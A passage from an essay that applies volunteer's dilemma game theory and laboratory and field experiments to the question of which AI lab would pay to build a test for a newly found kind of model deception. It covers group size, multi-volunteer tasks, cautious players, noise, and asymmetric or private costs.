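The major US AI companies also differ from anonymous witnesses in that they know who their rivals are, can talk to them, and can often tell which of them is best equipped for a task. On 29 September 2026, their representatives crowded around a single table at the White House for a meeting with President Trump, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments that day, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,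 2026). These companies also deal with one another repeatedly. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) relies on symmetric equilibria, but says that the usual justification for them fails when players interact repeatedly and can respond to what others did before.

All this makes a one-volunteer equilibrium more plausible for labs than for strangers, but it does not settle which lab will volunteer. Suppose one lab discovers a new kind of deception and another has the largest safety team. The first may expect the larger team to build a test for it, while the second expects the discoverer to do so, and both hold back. This is not an equilibrium, because each is wrong about the other, and the formula does not limit how often it could happen. A meeting does not solve the problem unless somebody assigns the work. Basu summarised the White House's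 terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which leaves open who should do work that would benefit all the labs.

There are also equilibria between these extremes. Kopányi-Peuker notes that some players may never volunteer while the rest do so with equal probability. Suppose there are ten labs, r is 0.5, and everybody knows that only two of them would ever consider building the test. Those two behave as if they were the only labs, and the chance of failure is 25% instead of 46%. The other eight have no reason to volunteer, since holding back gives them an average payoff of 7.5. A count of all AI developers can therefore greatly overstate the problem, because the chance of failure depends on how many of them the others regard as possible volunteers.

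### When the task needs several volunteers

Governments might ignore a warning about a dangerous capability unless two labs have each investigated it and reached the same conclusion. In that case, a lab that investigates alone spends resources and gets no benefit.

Nöldeke and Peña analyse such games, in which a task succeeds if at least k players volunteer and nobody recovers the cost if it fails. A player's effort makes a difference only if exactly k − 1 of the others volunteer. In a symmetric equilibrium where anyone volunteers, the chance of that must equal r. When k is 2, the condition is

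(n − 1) × p × (1 − p)^(n−2) = r.

With four labs, the left-hand side has a maximum of 0.44, when p is one third. If r is 0.5, no value of p satisfies the condition, so nobody acts in the only symmetric equilibrium. At the original cost of 4, r is 0.4, and a group of four can still succeed. The table compares the chance of success for tasks that need one volunteer and tasks that need two, using the symmetric equilibrium that is best for the labs.

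| Number of labs | Success if one volunteer is enough | Success if the task needs two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 81% |
| 4 | 71% | 63% |
| 5 | 68% | 52% |
| 7 | 66% | 37% |
| 8 | 65% | 0% |

Requiring two volunteers instead of one slightly raises the chance of success for three labs, because they can't leave the whole job to one lab. In larger groups it greatly lowers the chance, and with eight labs cooperation collapses. When costs are lower, cooperation can survive in much larger groups. In an example from Nöldeke and Peña, where a task needs six volunteers and r is 0.2, success remains possible in groups of up to 22. If costs are low enough, it remains possible in groups of any size.

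Each lab's payoff also falls as the group grows, unlike in the ordinary volunteer's dilemma. When two volunteers are needed and r is 0.4, the expected payoff is 5.2 in a group of three, 3.0 in a group of seven and 0 in a group of eight.

Pessimism can also prevent action when a task needs two volunteers. A lab that expects nobody else to act will do nothing, though it would do the work itself if one volunteer were enough. Universal inaction is therefore always an equilibrium when two are needed. Naming two labs to do the task would solve the problem in a group of any size, provided that each trusts the other to act. Each would then get 6 by doing its part and 0 by dropping out.

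### When some labs plan for the worst

The standard analysis assumes that players weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, adds players who consider only the worst possible outcome, partly to explain why large groups in experiments usually find a volunteer. For these players, the worst result of volunteering is b − c and the worst result of holding back is 0, so they always volunteer, however many others might. A lab might reason this way about a severe danger if it had no idea what its rivals were doing.

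In Guha's model, the other players know roughly how common these cautious people are and free-ride on them. Success can still become less likely as small groups grow, but it is certain once a group is large enough to contain a cautious member. In one example, r is 0.1 and a fifth of the people are cautious. The chance that nobody volunteers rises from 0.9% in groups of two to 3.2% in groups of four, then falls to zero in groups of five. Without the cautious people, it would be 5.6% in groups of five and would keep rising with group size. As long as the cost stays below the benefit, raising it doesn't change what the cautious people do.

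Relying on cautious members can make failure more likely if there are fewer of them than people think. If only a tenth are cautious but the others expect a fifth, the chance of failure in groups of six is 40%, compared with 6% if nobody were cautious. A lab with a strong reputation for safety could do similar harm if its rivals left a task to it and it did not do it.

Guha gets certain success by assuming that every group contains exactly the stated share of cautious people, so a group of five with a one-fifth share always has one. A real group of five labs might have none. If each lab independently had a one-in-five chance of being cautious, and all the labs knew this, cautious labs would make no difference in small groups, because the others would act less often, by just enough to offset them. With r at 0.1, cautious labs would lower the chance of failure only in groups of twelve or more.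 With r at 0.5, they would lower it in groups of five or more, from 42% to 33% with five labs and from 46% to 11% with ten.

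## What experiments found when groups grew

The theory predicts that in larger groups, each member is less likely to volunteer and the group is more likely to have no volunteer. The first prediction can hold without the second, because a larger group has more potential volunteers. With r at 0.5, five labs fail more often than two only if each of the five has less than about a 0.24 chance of building the deception test. In the symmetric equilibrium, that chance is 0.16. Experiments have often found that members of larger groups volunteer less, but the decline has rarely been steep enough to leave larger groups without a volunteer more often.

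### Groups of two to about a hundred

Franzen (1995), in *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*, compared several games that people played only once. People cooperated less in larger groups in the volunteer's dilemma, but group size made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma. According to Kopányi-Peuker, 203 people each answered a questionnaire about one of eight group sizes, from 2 to 101, and Franzen sorted them into groups afterwards. They volunteered more often than in the symmetric equilibrium, and the rate did not fall with every increase in group size. Guha reports that groups of more than nine always had a volunteer. But there was an average of only about 25 people per size, so the results for the largest groups probably rest on individual answers, not complete groups.

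People who play only once may not have worked out what to do, but practice did not bring the results in line with the second prediction, that larger groups would more often have no volunteer. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 play the game 20 times. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but those groups were still less likely to have no volunteer. Guha describes the improvement as starting only above a certain group size. Guha also reports volunteering rates from an experiment by Healy and Pate, 51% in pairs and 26% in groups of six, which imply that pairs failed about 24% of the time and groups of six about 17%.

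Kopányi-Peuker's experiment had complete groups of up to about a hundred people. The 648 participants, in Amsterdam and Valencia, each decided once whether to volunteer. If anyone in a group volunteered, every member received €10, and each volunteer paid €5 or €8, depending on the group. The table compares the results with the symmetric equilibrium.

| Group size and cost | Share who volunteered | Share in equilibrium | Groups with a volunteer | Chance of a volunteer in equilibrium |
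|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3, €5** | 31% | 29% | 67% of 33 groups | 65% |
| **3, €8** | 20% | 11% | 41% of 32 groups | 28% |
| **15, €5** | 20% | 5% | All 6 | 52% |
| **15, €8** | 11% | 2% | All 6 | 21% |
| **39, €5** | 23% | 2% | The only group | 51% |
| **39, €8** | 23% | 0.6% | The only group | 20% |
| **103, €5** | 21% | 0.7% | The only group | 50% |
| **92, €8** | 18% | 0.2% | The only group | 20% |

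Groups of three at the lower cost behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. In larger groups, people volunteered far more often than it predicts. The rate of volunteering fell between groups of three and groups of fifteen, but it did not keep falling as groups grew further. The higher cost clearly reduced volunteering only in groups of three.

Every one of the larger groups had at least one volunteer, but this was partly luck. If 11% of people volunteer, a group of 15 has about a 17% chance of having no volunteer, and six such groups would all have one only about a third of the time. In groups of 39 or more, with volunteering rates around 20%, having no volunteer would be extremely rare.

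This much volunteering was wasteful but still worthwhile. In groups of 15 at the higher cost, people earned over four times as much as they would have in the symmetric equilibrium, because their groups got the €10. When Kopányi-Peuker asked people for their reasons, those who held back tended to say that they expected somebody else to volunteer. Few said that they minded ending up worse off than the others. These motives match the assumptions of the volunteer's dilemma, so people in large groups seem to have understood the game even though their choices did not match the formula.

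### When people don't know how many others could act

A lab may not know how many others could do a piece of safety work. *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty* (Hillenbrand and Winter, 2017) studied this uncertainty with 438 people at the University of Bonn. Some knew that their group had three members. Others knew only that it was equally likely to have two, three or four members, or that it was equally likely to have one, three or five. The benefit was €10, and volunteering cost €4 or €5.

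In theory, uncertainty about group size should increase volunteering even if the average size stays at three. Suppose r is 0.5 and each person volunteers with probability 0.29, the equilibrium for a group known to have three members. The chance that nobody else acts is then 50%. If the group is equally likely to have one, three or five members, that chance is 100%, 50% or 25%, which averages 58%. Volunteering is now the better choice, so people do it more until the average falls back to 50%, which happens when each volunteers with probability 0.39.

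People did volunteer more when they were unsure of the group's size. The rate was 41% with a known group of three, 53% when the size could be two, three or four, and 61% when it could be one, three or five. The theory had predicted that the first increase would be only two or three percentage points and that the second would be larger. Hillenbrand and Winter suggest that uncertainty also changed people's motives. Those who were unsure of the group's size gave more weight to duty and the project's success, and less to avoiding being taken advantage of.

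If everyone volunteered at these average rates, groups known to have three members would fail about 21% of the time, compared with 12% and 15% under the two kinds of doubt about group size.

### Teams of 3, 30 and 300

Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, studied the game outside the laboratory. They advertised an ordinary job on Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker rated 30 online comments, partly for hate speech, and earned €0.90. The researchers then asked for a volunteer from the worker's team to rate 30 more. If at least one person agreed, everyone in the team would receive another €0.90. Most workers had taken about 8 to 17 minutes to rate the first batch, so volunteering meant giving up a meaningful amount of time.

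Over 1,700 people worked in teams of 3, 30 or 300. Between 51% and 55% volunteered at each team size, with no significant difference between sizes. Afterwards, 93% of the workers could recall the size of their team, so they had not overlooked it. An earlier experiment with 2,733 people on the same website gave almost the same result.

Workers in teams did free-ride to some extent, with 53% doing the second batch, compared with 68% of workers whose bonus depended only on their own choice. But workers in teams of 300 free-rode no more than those in teams of three. When there was no bonus at all, 27% of workers still did the second batch. If that many people will do a task for nothing, a team of 30 is almost certain to include at least one of them. Large teams do duplicate work, however. At the observed rates, a team of 300 would have about 150 volunteers for a job that needed one.

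Hillenbrand and colleagues also asked workers how likely it was that a teammate would volunteer. Workers who thought it likely volunteered more, whereas a free-rider would volunteer less. Hillenbrand and Winter had found the same among participants in Bonn. People may want to do what they think is normal and not look lazy, or those who are going to volunteer may assume that others are like them. Because the workers' beliefs weren't varied experimentally, the correlation can't show that telling people about other volunteers would lead more people to volunteer.

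Hillenbrand and colleagues suspected that team size mattered so little here because the ratings were for real research on hate speech, and this purpose made people think less strategically. They ran a further experiment with 338 people and told some of them that nobody would use the second batch of ratings. Among them, 72% volunteered in teams of 3 and 55% in teams of 30, a significant difference. When the ratings did have a use, 73% and 64% volunteered, and the difference was not significant. However, the two gaps are 17 and 9 percentage points, and with roughly 85 people in each of the four conditions, chance could easily account for the difference between them. It remains plausible that a worthwhile purpose reduces free-riding, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

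### How unpredictability helps large groups

In the symmetric equilibrium, large groups can fail often only because each person's chance of volunteering shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If each person's chance instead stayed at 10% or higher, a group of 50 would fail at most about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). A group of five could still fail up to 59% of the time.

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, explain how such a floor could arise. They use quantal response equilibrium, in which players are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so, and expect the same of others. This "noise" in their choices may come from distraction, miscalculation, or motives that an observer cannot see, such as a sense of duty that varies from day to day.

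Let D be the amount by which volunteering pays better than holding back. Volunteering always costs c, and it brings in b only if nobody else acts, so

D = b(1 − p)^(n−1) − c.

In the symmetric equilibrium without noise, D is exactly zero. With noise, the chance of volunteering rises smoothly with D. A common version of the formula is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−D/μ)),

where μ measures the noise. If μ is close to zero, players nearly always choose whichever option pays better. If it is very large, they might as well toss a coin. The equilibrium is the value of p that satisfies both equations, so that each player responds to the others' noisy behaviour with the same noisy behaviour.

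However large the group, volunteering is at most c worse than holding back, so each person's chance of volunteering never falls below 1/(1 + e^(c/μ)). When c is 5 and μ is 2.5, that minimum is 12%. The next table gives the chance that nobody volunteers when b is 10 and c is 5.

| Group size | No noise | Some noise (μ = 1) | More noise (μ = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 35% | 29% | 23% |
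| 5 | 42% | 29% | 19% |
| 10 | 46% | 27% | 12% |
| 20 | 48% | 23% | 5% |
| 100 | 50% | 12% | Below 0.1% |

With more noise, failure becomes rarer each time the group grows. With only some noise, failure becomes slightly more common as the group grows from two to five, then rarer. The original prediction may therefore be roughly right for very small groups even if it is badly wrong for large ones.

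Goeree and colleagues found that quantal response equilibrium could explain why their larger groups failed less, but it fits Kopányi-Peuker's data less well. Matching the 21% volunteering rate in a group of 103 at a cost of €5 requires a noise parameter, μ, of about 3.8. In groups of three, the same μ gives rates of about 40% at €5 and 30% at €8, but the actual rates were 31% and 20%. It also gives a rate of about 11% in the largest group at €8, where 18% volunteered. So a single noise level cannot explain all the volunteering in the large groups.

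Part of the explanation may be that some people are more willing to volunteer than others. Goeree and colleagues found large differences between individuals, and Guha reports that in their larger groups some people always volunteered and others never did. If one person in ten always volunteers, the average rate never falls below 10%, just as it would if everybody had a 10% chance of volunteering on impulse. The two cases are hard to tell apart in a large group of strangers, but they differ a great deal in a small group whose members stay the same. If five people each act on impulse, the group will succeed at some tasks and fail at others. If some people always volunteer, a group of five that includes one of them will succeed every time, while a group without one has no such guarantee.

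### When one person is more reliable than a group

Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, asks when someone in need is better off with one bystander than with several. The answer depends on how many people would help if alone. In the standard volunteer's dilemma everyone would, so a lone bystander always helps and any group does worse. Campos-Mercade adds people who would never help, because they would lose more by helping than they would gain. Everyone knows the share of willing people in the population, but not which of the others are willing.

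When the model is applied to the deception test, with r at 0.5 and five labs, each lab builds with probability 0.16 in the ordinary symmetric equilibrium. If only some labs are willing to build, those labs build more often, which brings the average back to 0.16. The group's chance of success therefore stays at 58% as long as the willing share is at least 16%. Below that, every willing lab builds for certain, but the group may have no willing labs.

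| Share of labs that are willing | Chance that a willing lab builds in a group of five | Chance that a lone lab builds | Chance that at least one of five builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 90% | 58% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 58% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 41% |

A lone lab is more reliable than a group of five if more than 58% of labs are willing to volunteer, and less reliable otherwise. In general, the threshold is 1 − r^(n/(n−1)), the success rate of a group of n labs that are all willing.

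Campos-Mercade tested the model on 378 people at the University of Hamburg. People deciding alone or in groups of two or three each had €10 and could pay €3 to make sure that a recipient got €5. A second payment added nothing. Payers got no money back, so their only benefit was any satisfaction they took in the recipient's gain. Over the whole experiment, 56% paid when they were alone, 43% in pairs and 36% in groups of three. At those rates, the recipient would get the money 56%, 68% and 74% of the time, so the recipient would do better with a larger group even though each member was less likely to pay.

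That average does not show the effect of who else is in the group. Campos-Mercade classed people as willing if they had paid when first deciding alone, then put people into pools of six and told them how many of the six were willing. In groups of three, willing people paid 60% of the time if most of their pool was unwilling, but only 40% if most of it was willing. In pairs, the figures were 69% and 52%. When they decided alone, they paid about 85% of the time in either pool. So they held back in groups because they expected somebody else to pay, not because the composition of the pool had changed how much they cared about the recipient.

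People also stated in advance what they would do for each possible mix of willing and unwilling members in a pool of six. If all six were willing, a lone person was 18 percentage points more likely to help than a pair and 9 points more likely than a group of three. If only one was willing, pairs were 19 points more likely to help than a lone person, and groups of three were 29 points more likely. Lone people and groups were about equally likely to help when five of the six (83%) were willing.

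Campos-Mercade reanalysed 80 bystander studies from a review by Fischer and colleagues to see whether the same held outside this game. A lone person was more likely to help than a group in 32 of them, and less likely in 48. Based on a straight line fitted to the results, a victim was typically better off with one bystander only if at least about 80% of people would help when alone. Darley and Latané's seizure experiment fits this well, since 85% of lone students reported the seizure and groups would have been about as reliable.

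Even so, the 80% figure is only a rough guide. Campos-Mercade points out that luck alone would produce some of the pattern, because a study in which unusually many lone bystanders happened to help would show both a high rate for lone bystanders and a large advantage over groups. The willing share explains only about a fifth of the variation between the studies. Campos-Mercade also cites an analysis by Philpot and colleagues of surveillance footage from several countries, which found that victims were on average more likely to get help when more people were present.

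### From students to AI companies

The most reassuring results come from groups much larger than the handful of leading AI labs. In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, groups of three had no volunteer 33% of the time at the lower cost and 59% at the higher, though cost did not matter in larger groups. The individual volunteering rates in the other experiments imply failure in about 11% of the online teams of three, 21% of Hillenbrand and Winter's groups of known size, and 26% of Campos-Mercade's groups of three. A few labs could well leave an expensive task undone, even if a group of a hundred strangers would do it.

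Companies may also have less of the unpredictability that helps groups. A student can give up €5 on impulse, but a researcher who wants to build the deception test needs managers to release staff and computing power, and a board may ask why a rival shouldn't pay for it instead. The more people who have to agree, the more likely it is that someone's calculation will override the researcher's impulse. Kopányi-Peuker found that economics students volunteered less often than others. People who are used to such calculations may free-ride more, although those who choose to study economics could also differ in other ways.

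Differences between players probably apply to AI labs better than noise does. Some labs may volunteer regularly because of their founding purpose or staff with strong views. But the experiments drew new people from a large pool, whereas the leading labs are mostly the same from one task to the next. If none of them volunteers regularly, the problem will recur with every task, and an average over thousands of students will not reveal it.

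In all these experiments, a larger loss for the volunteer didn't make anyone else better off, whereas a lab's rivals may gain when it loses ground. The people who held back in Kopányi-Peuker's groups got the same €10 whether the volunteer had paid €5 or €8. Participants in that experiment cared little about ending up behind the others, but a company has to care more about falling behind its competitors. The results are therefore a better guide to tasks that would do little to weaken a lab against its rivals, such as publishing a test it has already built for itself, than to disclosing a flaw that might drive customers away.

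A lab that finds a new kind of deception in its own model may not know whether anybody else has noticed it, and so may not know how many potential volunteers there are. In Hillenbrand and Winter's experiment, people volunteered most when there was a one-in-three chance that they were alone. A lab with similar doubts has more reason to act than one that knows four others are looking at the same problem. Secrecy between labs may accidentally preserve this incentive, though it also makes duplicated work more likely.

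In Campos-Mercade's model, persuading more labs that a danger is serious may not make it more likely that any of them acts. In the example with five labs, raising the share of willing labs from 40% to 90% leaves the chance that at least one builds the test at 58%, because each willing lab relies more on the others. Persuasion helps if hardly any labs were willing to begin with, or if it makes the willing labs value the test more, which lowers r. If 90% of labs would build the test if it were up to them alone, assigning it to one lab chosen at random would raise the chance of success from 58% to 90%, but if only 10% would, it would lower the chance from 41% to 10%.

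## When developers' costs and benefits differ

Most of the examples so far have given the labs identical costs and benefits, but real labs differ. One may already employ people who study deception, while another may have more customers to lose if a deceptive model causes a scandal. Such differences could help by giving everyone a reason to expect a particular lab to do the work. In the mixed equilibrium, however, labs with lower costs or more to gain are less likely to do it.

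### The cheapest provider holds back

Suppose the deception test is worth 10 to each of three labs, and that building it would cost Lab A 2, Lab B 4 and Lab C 5. Their cost-benefit ratios are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. As before, a lab leaves its choice to chance only if building and holding back pay the same, which happens when the chance that no other lab builds equals its own ratio. If q is a lab's chance of holding back, so that p = 1 − q, the conditions are:

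- for Lab A, q(B) × q(C) = 0.2
- for Lab B, q(A) × q(C) = 0.4
- for Lab C, q(A) × q(B) = 0.5

Each q appears twice, so multiplying the three lines together gives the square of q(A) × q(B) × q(C), which is 0.04. The chance that all three labs hold back is the square root of this, 0.2. Dividing 0.2 by each lab's ratio gives that lab's q: 1 for Lab A, 0.5 for Lab B and 0.4 for Lab C. Lab A never builds the test, Lab B builds it with probability 0.5, and Lab C, which has the highest cost, builds it with probability 0.6.

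Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, derived the general formula. With n labs,

q(i) = (r(1) × r(2) × … × r(n))^(1/(n−1)) / r(i),

so a lab with a higher ratio volunteers more often. This happens because each lab's ratio determines how the others must behave. Lab A has so little to lose by building that it will hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that somebody else will build, so Labs B and C must build often. Lab C will hold back if it is only 50% sure, so Labs A and B can build less.

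Lowering one lab's cost can make that lab less likely to build. If Lab A's cost were 3 instead of 2, it would build with probability 0.18, and the other two labs with probabilities 0.39 and 0.51. When its cost is cut to 2, Lab A stops building and the other two become more likely to build. The chance that nobody builds still falls, from 24% to 20%.

The example is at the limit of what the formula allows. If Lab A's cost fell below 2, it would build rather than accept a 20% risk of having no test, so there would be no equilibrium in which all three labs choose at random. Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, show that in the remaining equilibria either one lab is certain to volunteer or a smaller set of labs choose at random, while the rest hold back. Within that smaller set, labs with lower costs still build less often. With Lab A's cost at 1,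 for example, one equilibrium has Lab A building 60% of the time, Lab B 90% of the time, and Lab C never.

### Why the cheapest provider is the likelier volunteer

Diekmann doubted that people would behave this way. If three bystanders see someone drowning and only one of them can swim, the formula makes the swimmer the least likely to jump in. He thought the equilibrium in which the strongest player acts alone was much more realistic. With n identical labs, there are n equilibria in which one lab acts alone, and no basis for choosing among them. When the labs differ, the strongest one stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on the most prominent option.

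The payoffs also favour this outcome. Lab A gets 8 by building the test itself, the same as it expects in the mixed equilibrium, while Lab B's payoff rises from 6 to 10 and Lab C's from 5 to 10. Lab A still ends up with less than the others, which is why Diekmann describes strong players as being exploited by their weaker co-players.

Lab A also risks less by building than by holding back. If it builds and another lab does too, it has wasted 2. If it holds back and nobody builds, it has missed out on 8. Lab C loses 5 from either mistake. When neither lab knows what its rivals will do, Lab A therefore has a stronger reason to build. Game theorists call an equilibrium "risk dominant" when it does better in this kind of comparison. Kawagoe and colleagues prove that, in groups of any size, an equilibrium with a low-cost volunteer risk-dominates one with a higher-cost volunteer.

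In Myatt and Wallace's *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, players revise their choices over time and occasionally make mistakes. In the long run, the volunteer may be someone with a relatively high cost whose behaviour is more stable, rather than the player with the lowest cost. A lab that has reliably done such work before might keep doing it even once a rival could do it at lower cost.

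### Experiments in which people could see the difference

Diekmann tested the competing predictions on 328 students at the University of Mannheim. They filled in a questionnaire about a game in which a volunteer secured 100 points, worth 10 German marks, for each player. He analysed the answers of the 301 students who showed they understood the game. The table gives the results for pairs with unequal costs.

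| Costs of the two players | Cheaper player volunteered | Costlier player volunteered | Mixed equilibrium (cheaper, costlier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 50 | 67% | 45% | 50%, 60% |
| 20 and 80 | 84% | 7% | 20%, 80% |
| 10 and 50 | 95% | 19% | 50%, 90% |

The player with the lower cost volunteered more often in every case, and much more often when the costs were far apart. The mixed equilibrium clearly mispredicted who would volunteer, but its predictions of how often nobody would were nearly right. It predicted failure in 20%, 16% and 5% of pairs, and the observed rates imply 18%, 15% and 4%. The close match may be a coincidence, because for pairs with equal costs of 50 the equilibrium predicted 25% and the observed rate implies 15%.

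The results for groups of five were less clear. When one player had a cost of 40 and the other four had a cost of 50, only 30% of the players with the lower cost volunteered, compared with 56% of those with the higher cost. Each figure comes from 27 people. Diekmann suspected that the 56% was a fluke, since he had never seen so much volunteering in groups of that size. Kawagoe and colleagues later reanalysed all his results for unequal costs and found that quantal response equilibrium fitted them better than either the mixed equilibrium or risk dominance.

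A later experiment suggests that, with practice, groups of five can settle on the member with the lowest cost as the volunteer. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, had 252 students in Zurich play a game in which one person could steal 50 units from each of two or five others. Any victim could pay to recover everybody's money. When the price was 25 units for every victim, victims paid 47% of the time in groups of two and 24% in groups of five. In other groups, the price was 25 for one victim and 35 for the rest. The victim with the lower price then paid 88% of the time in groups of two and 73% in groups of five, while the others hardly ever paid. By the last five of the 15 rounds, that victim's rates had risen to 90% and 84%.

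Groups in which one member's cost was 25 and the others' costs were higher recovered the money more often than groups in which everyone's cost was 25, because the difference showed who should act. Przepiorka and Diekmann also describe a field experiment by Cramer and colleagues in which people heard someone fall off a ladder. Trained nurses who were with another person were as likely to help as people who were alone, but students who were with another person were less likely to help.

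Healy and Pate (2009), in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied what happens when several members of a group share the lowest cost. They had 144 students at Loyola Marymount University play 24 rounds in pairs or groups of six. If anyone volunteered, every member of the group received a dollar. Volunteering cost each member either 20 or 60 cents, and the experimenters redrew these costs every round. In groups of six with unequal costs, three members had the low cost and three had the high cost. The next table shows how often people volunteered when they knew the costs in their group.

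| Own cost and others' costs | Pairs | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Low, and everyone else's is low | 51% | 26% |
| High, and everyone else's is high | 37% | 21% |
| Low, and some others' are high | 92% | 53% |
| High, and some others' are low | 16% | 6.5% |

Low-cost members volunteered 92% of the time in pairs and 53% in groups of six, compared with 16% and 6.5% for high-cost members. With the high-cost members of the larger groups mostly out, the three low-cost members volunteered about as often as the symmetric equilibrium predicts for a group of three. A group can use cost differences to determine who should volunteer only if one member clearly has the lowest cost. If three labs could all build the test for about the same low cost, they would still face a volunteer's dilemma among themselves.

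### When the cheapest provider has less at stake

All of these experiments varied the cost of volunteering and kept the benefit the same for everyone. Kawagoe and colleagues varied both, in one-shot games with groups of two and three students at Chuo University in Tokyo. Volunteering cost some players 200 yen and others 400. In some sessions everyone had the same benefit. In others the players with the higher cost also had a larger benefit, but their cost-benefit ratio was never lower than that of the other players.

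In the sessions with equal benefits combined, 68% of low-cost players volunteered, compared with 27% of high-cost players. In the sessions where high-cost players had more to gain, 47% of low-cost players and 50% of high-cost players volunteered, so neither type stood out as the natural volunteer. The samples were small, with about 50 players of each type in the first set of sessions and 100 in the second. The cost-benefit ratios were also closer together in the second set, which alone might explain the change. Still, having two different reasons for choosing a volunteer, rather than one, may make it harder for people to agree.

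### When people cannot see each other's costs

In half of Healy and Pate's sessions, people knew their own cost but not whether each of the others had a high or low cost. Volunteering rose from about 38% to 46% overall. In pairs, 78% of people with a low cost volunteered, as did 36% of those with a high cost. In groups of six, the rates were 60% and 11%.

The extra volunteering did not make failure rarer. The volunteering rates imply that pairs had no volunteer about 19% of the time whether or not people could see the costs, while for groups of six the figure rose from 14% to 16% when costs were hidden. In pairs with unequal costs, the low-cost player volunteered 77% of the time instead of 92%, because that player no longer knew that the other's cost was high. Hiding costs hurt groups of six most when everyone's cost was high. Only about 10% of members then volunteered, presumably because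 they hoped that somebody else's cost was low. At that rate, the group would have no volunteer about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time when members knew that everyone's cost was high.

### The cut-off rule

Labs probably have a wider range of private costs than the two in that experiment. Suppose each lab knows what the deception test would cost it, but only how likely different costs are for its rivals. Each lab then builds the test if its cost is below some cut-off, c*, and holds back if it is above.

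Let F(c*) be the probability that a lab's cost is below the cut-off. The chance that none of a lab's n − 1 rivals builds is then (1 − F(c*))^(n−1). A lab whose cost is exactly c* must do equally well by building and by holding back, which gives

c* = b(1 − F(c*))^(n−1).

Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, use this rule for tasks that need any number of volunteers, with one volunteer as a worked example. The paradox disappears because a lab with a lower cost is always at least as willing to build as one with a higher cost.

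Suppose b is 1 and every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With two labs, the rule becomes c* = 1 − c*, so the cut-off is 0.5. Each lab builds half the time, and neither builds 25% of the time. For larger groups, the table compares this case with one in which every lab has a known cost of 0.5.

| Number of labs | Cut-off (also each lab's chance of building) | Chance that nobody builds | Same chance with a known cost of 0.5 |
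|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 24% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 20% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 14% | 46% |

When there are more labs, each lab needs a lower cost to be willing to build, but it is more likely that at least one has a very low cost. The second effect is stronger in this example, and Battaglini and Palfrey show that the chance of success approaches 100% as the number of labs grows.

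That result depends on costs that can be close to zero. If every lab's cost is instead between 0.4 and 0.6, adding labs can only produce a volunteer with a slightly lower cost. The chance that nobody builds then rises from 25% with two labs to 36% with five and 38% with ten, much as it does for identical labs. As the number of labs grows, this chance approaches 40%, the ratio of the lowest possible cost to the benefit.

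### Better for the labs, worse for everyone else

Battaglini and Palfrey found that when costs are private, average payoffs rise as the group grows. In the 2025 version of their paper, they also prove that no member does worse in a larger group, whatever that member's cost, even when the larger group is more likely to fail.

A lab whose cost c is below the cut-off c* builds the test and gets b − c, where b is its benefit from the test, however many rivals it has. A lab with a higher cost holds back and gets b − c* on average. Adding labs lowers the cut-off, so the labs that hold back do better. As the group grows, every lab's expected payoff approaches what a lab with the lowest possible cost would get by building the test itself.

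With costs between 0.4 and 0.6, the average payoff per lab rises from 0.525 with two labs to 0.566 with five and 0.582 with ten. Adding labs makes it more likely that nobody builds the test, but each lab is also less likely to bear the cost of building it, and this saving outweighs the added risk.

People outside the industry get no such saving. If the test is worth 7 to them, its expected value falls from 5.3 with two labs to 4.5 with five and 4.3 with ten. Battaglini and Palfrey measure only the players' welfare, so their result doesn't show that more labs would be better for society when outsiders bear much of the harm. If costs can be close to zero, outsiders benefit from extra labs because the test is more likely to get built.

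### Which lab would volunteer?

A lab's cost of doing safety work depends partly on its staff, computing power and access to models. A lab with experienced safety researchers would probably need less time to build the deception test than a newcomer would. A lab that notices a new kind of deception in its own unreleased model can study it immediately, while outsiders may not know that it exists.

The lab with the most resources isn't necessarily the cheapest provider, because building the test can delay its own models. A leading lab might build the test in half the time a rival would need, but if each week of delay costs it three times as much as it would cost the rival, the rival is the cheaper provider.

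The lab with the largest stake may not be the one with the lowest cost. A company with many customers has more to lose from an accident that destroys public trust in AI. Suppose Lab D would gain 10 from the test and could build it for 3, while Lab E would gain 20 but would have to spend 5. Lab E has the lower cost-benefit ratio (0.25 against 0.3), so it builds the test in the risk-dominant equilibrium. But the labs' combined payoff would be 2 higher if Lab D built it. Myatt and Wallace find that the cost of providing the good tends to be lower when the players who value it most also have the lowest costs.

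In the experiments where groups settled on the member with the lowest cost as the volunteer, everyone could see who that was. Labs can see roughly how large their rivals' safety teams are, but they can't easily tell what a particular test would cost another lab. They also have a reason to exaggerate their own costs, since everyone expects the lab with the lowest cost to run the test. How long a lab is willing to wait for another to act may reveal more about its cost than its own statements do.

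The burden also rotated in the experiments. Healy and Pate drew new costs every round, and Przepiorka and Diekmann reassigned roles, so the player with the lowest cost in one round could hope to free-ride in the next. But a lab with the best safety team for one task will probably have the best one for the next. It might grow unwilling to do the work every time, or decide that a reputation for good safety work is too expensive to keep.

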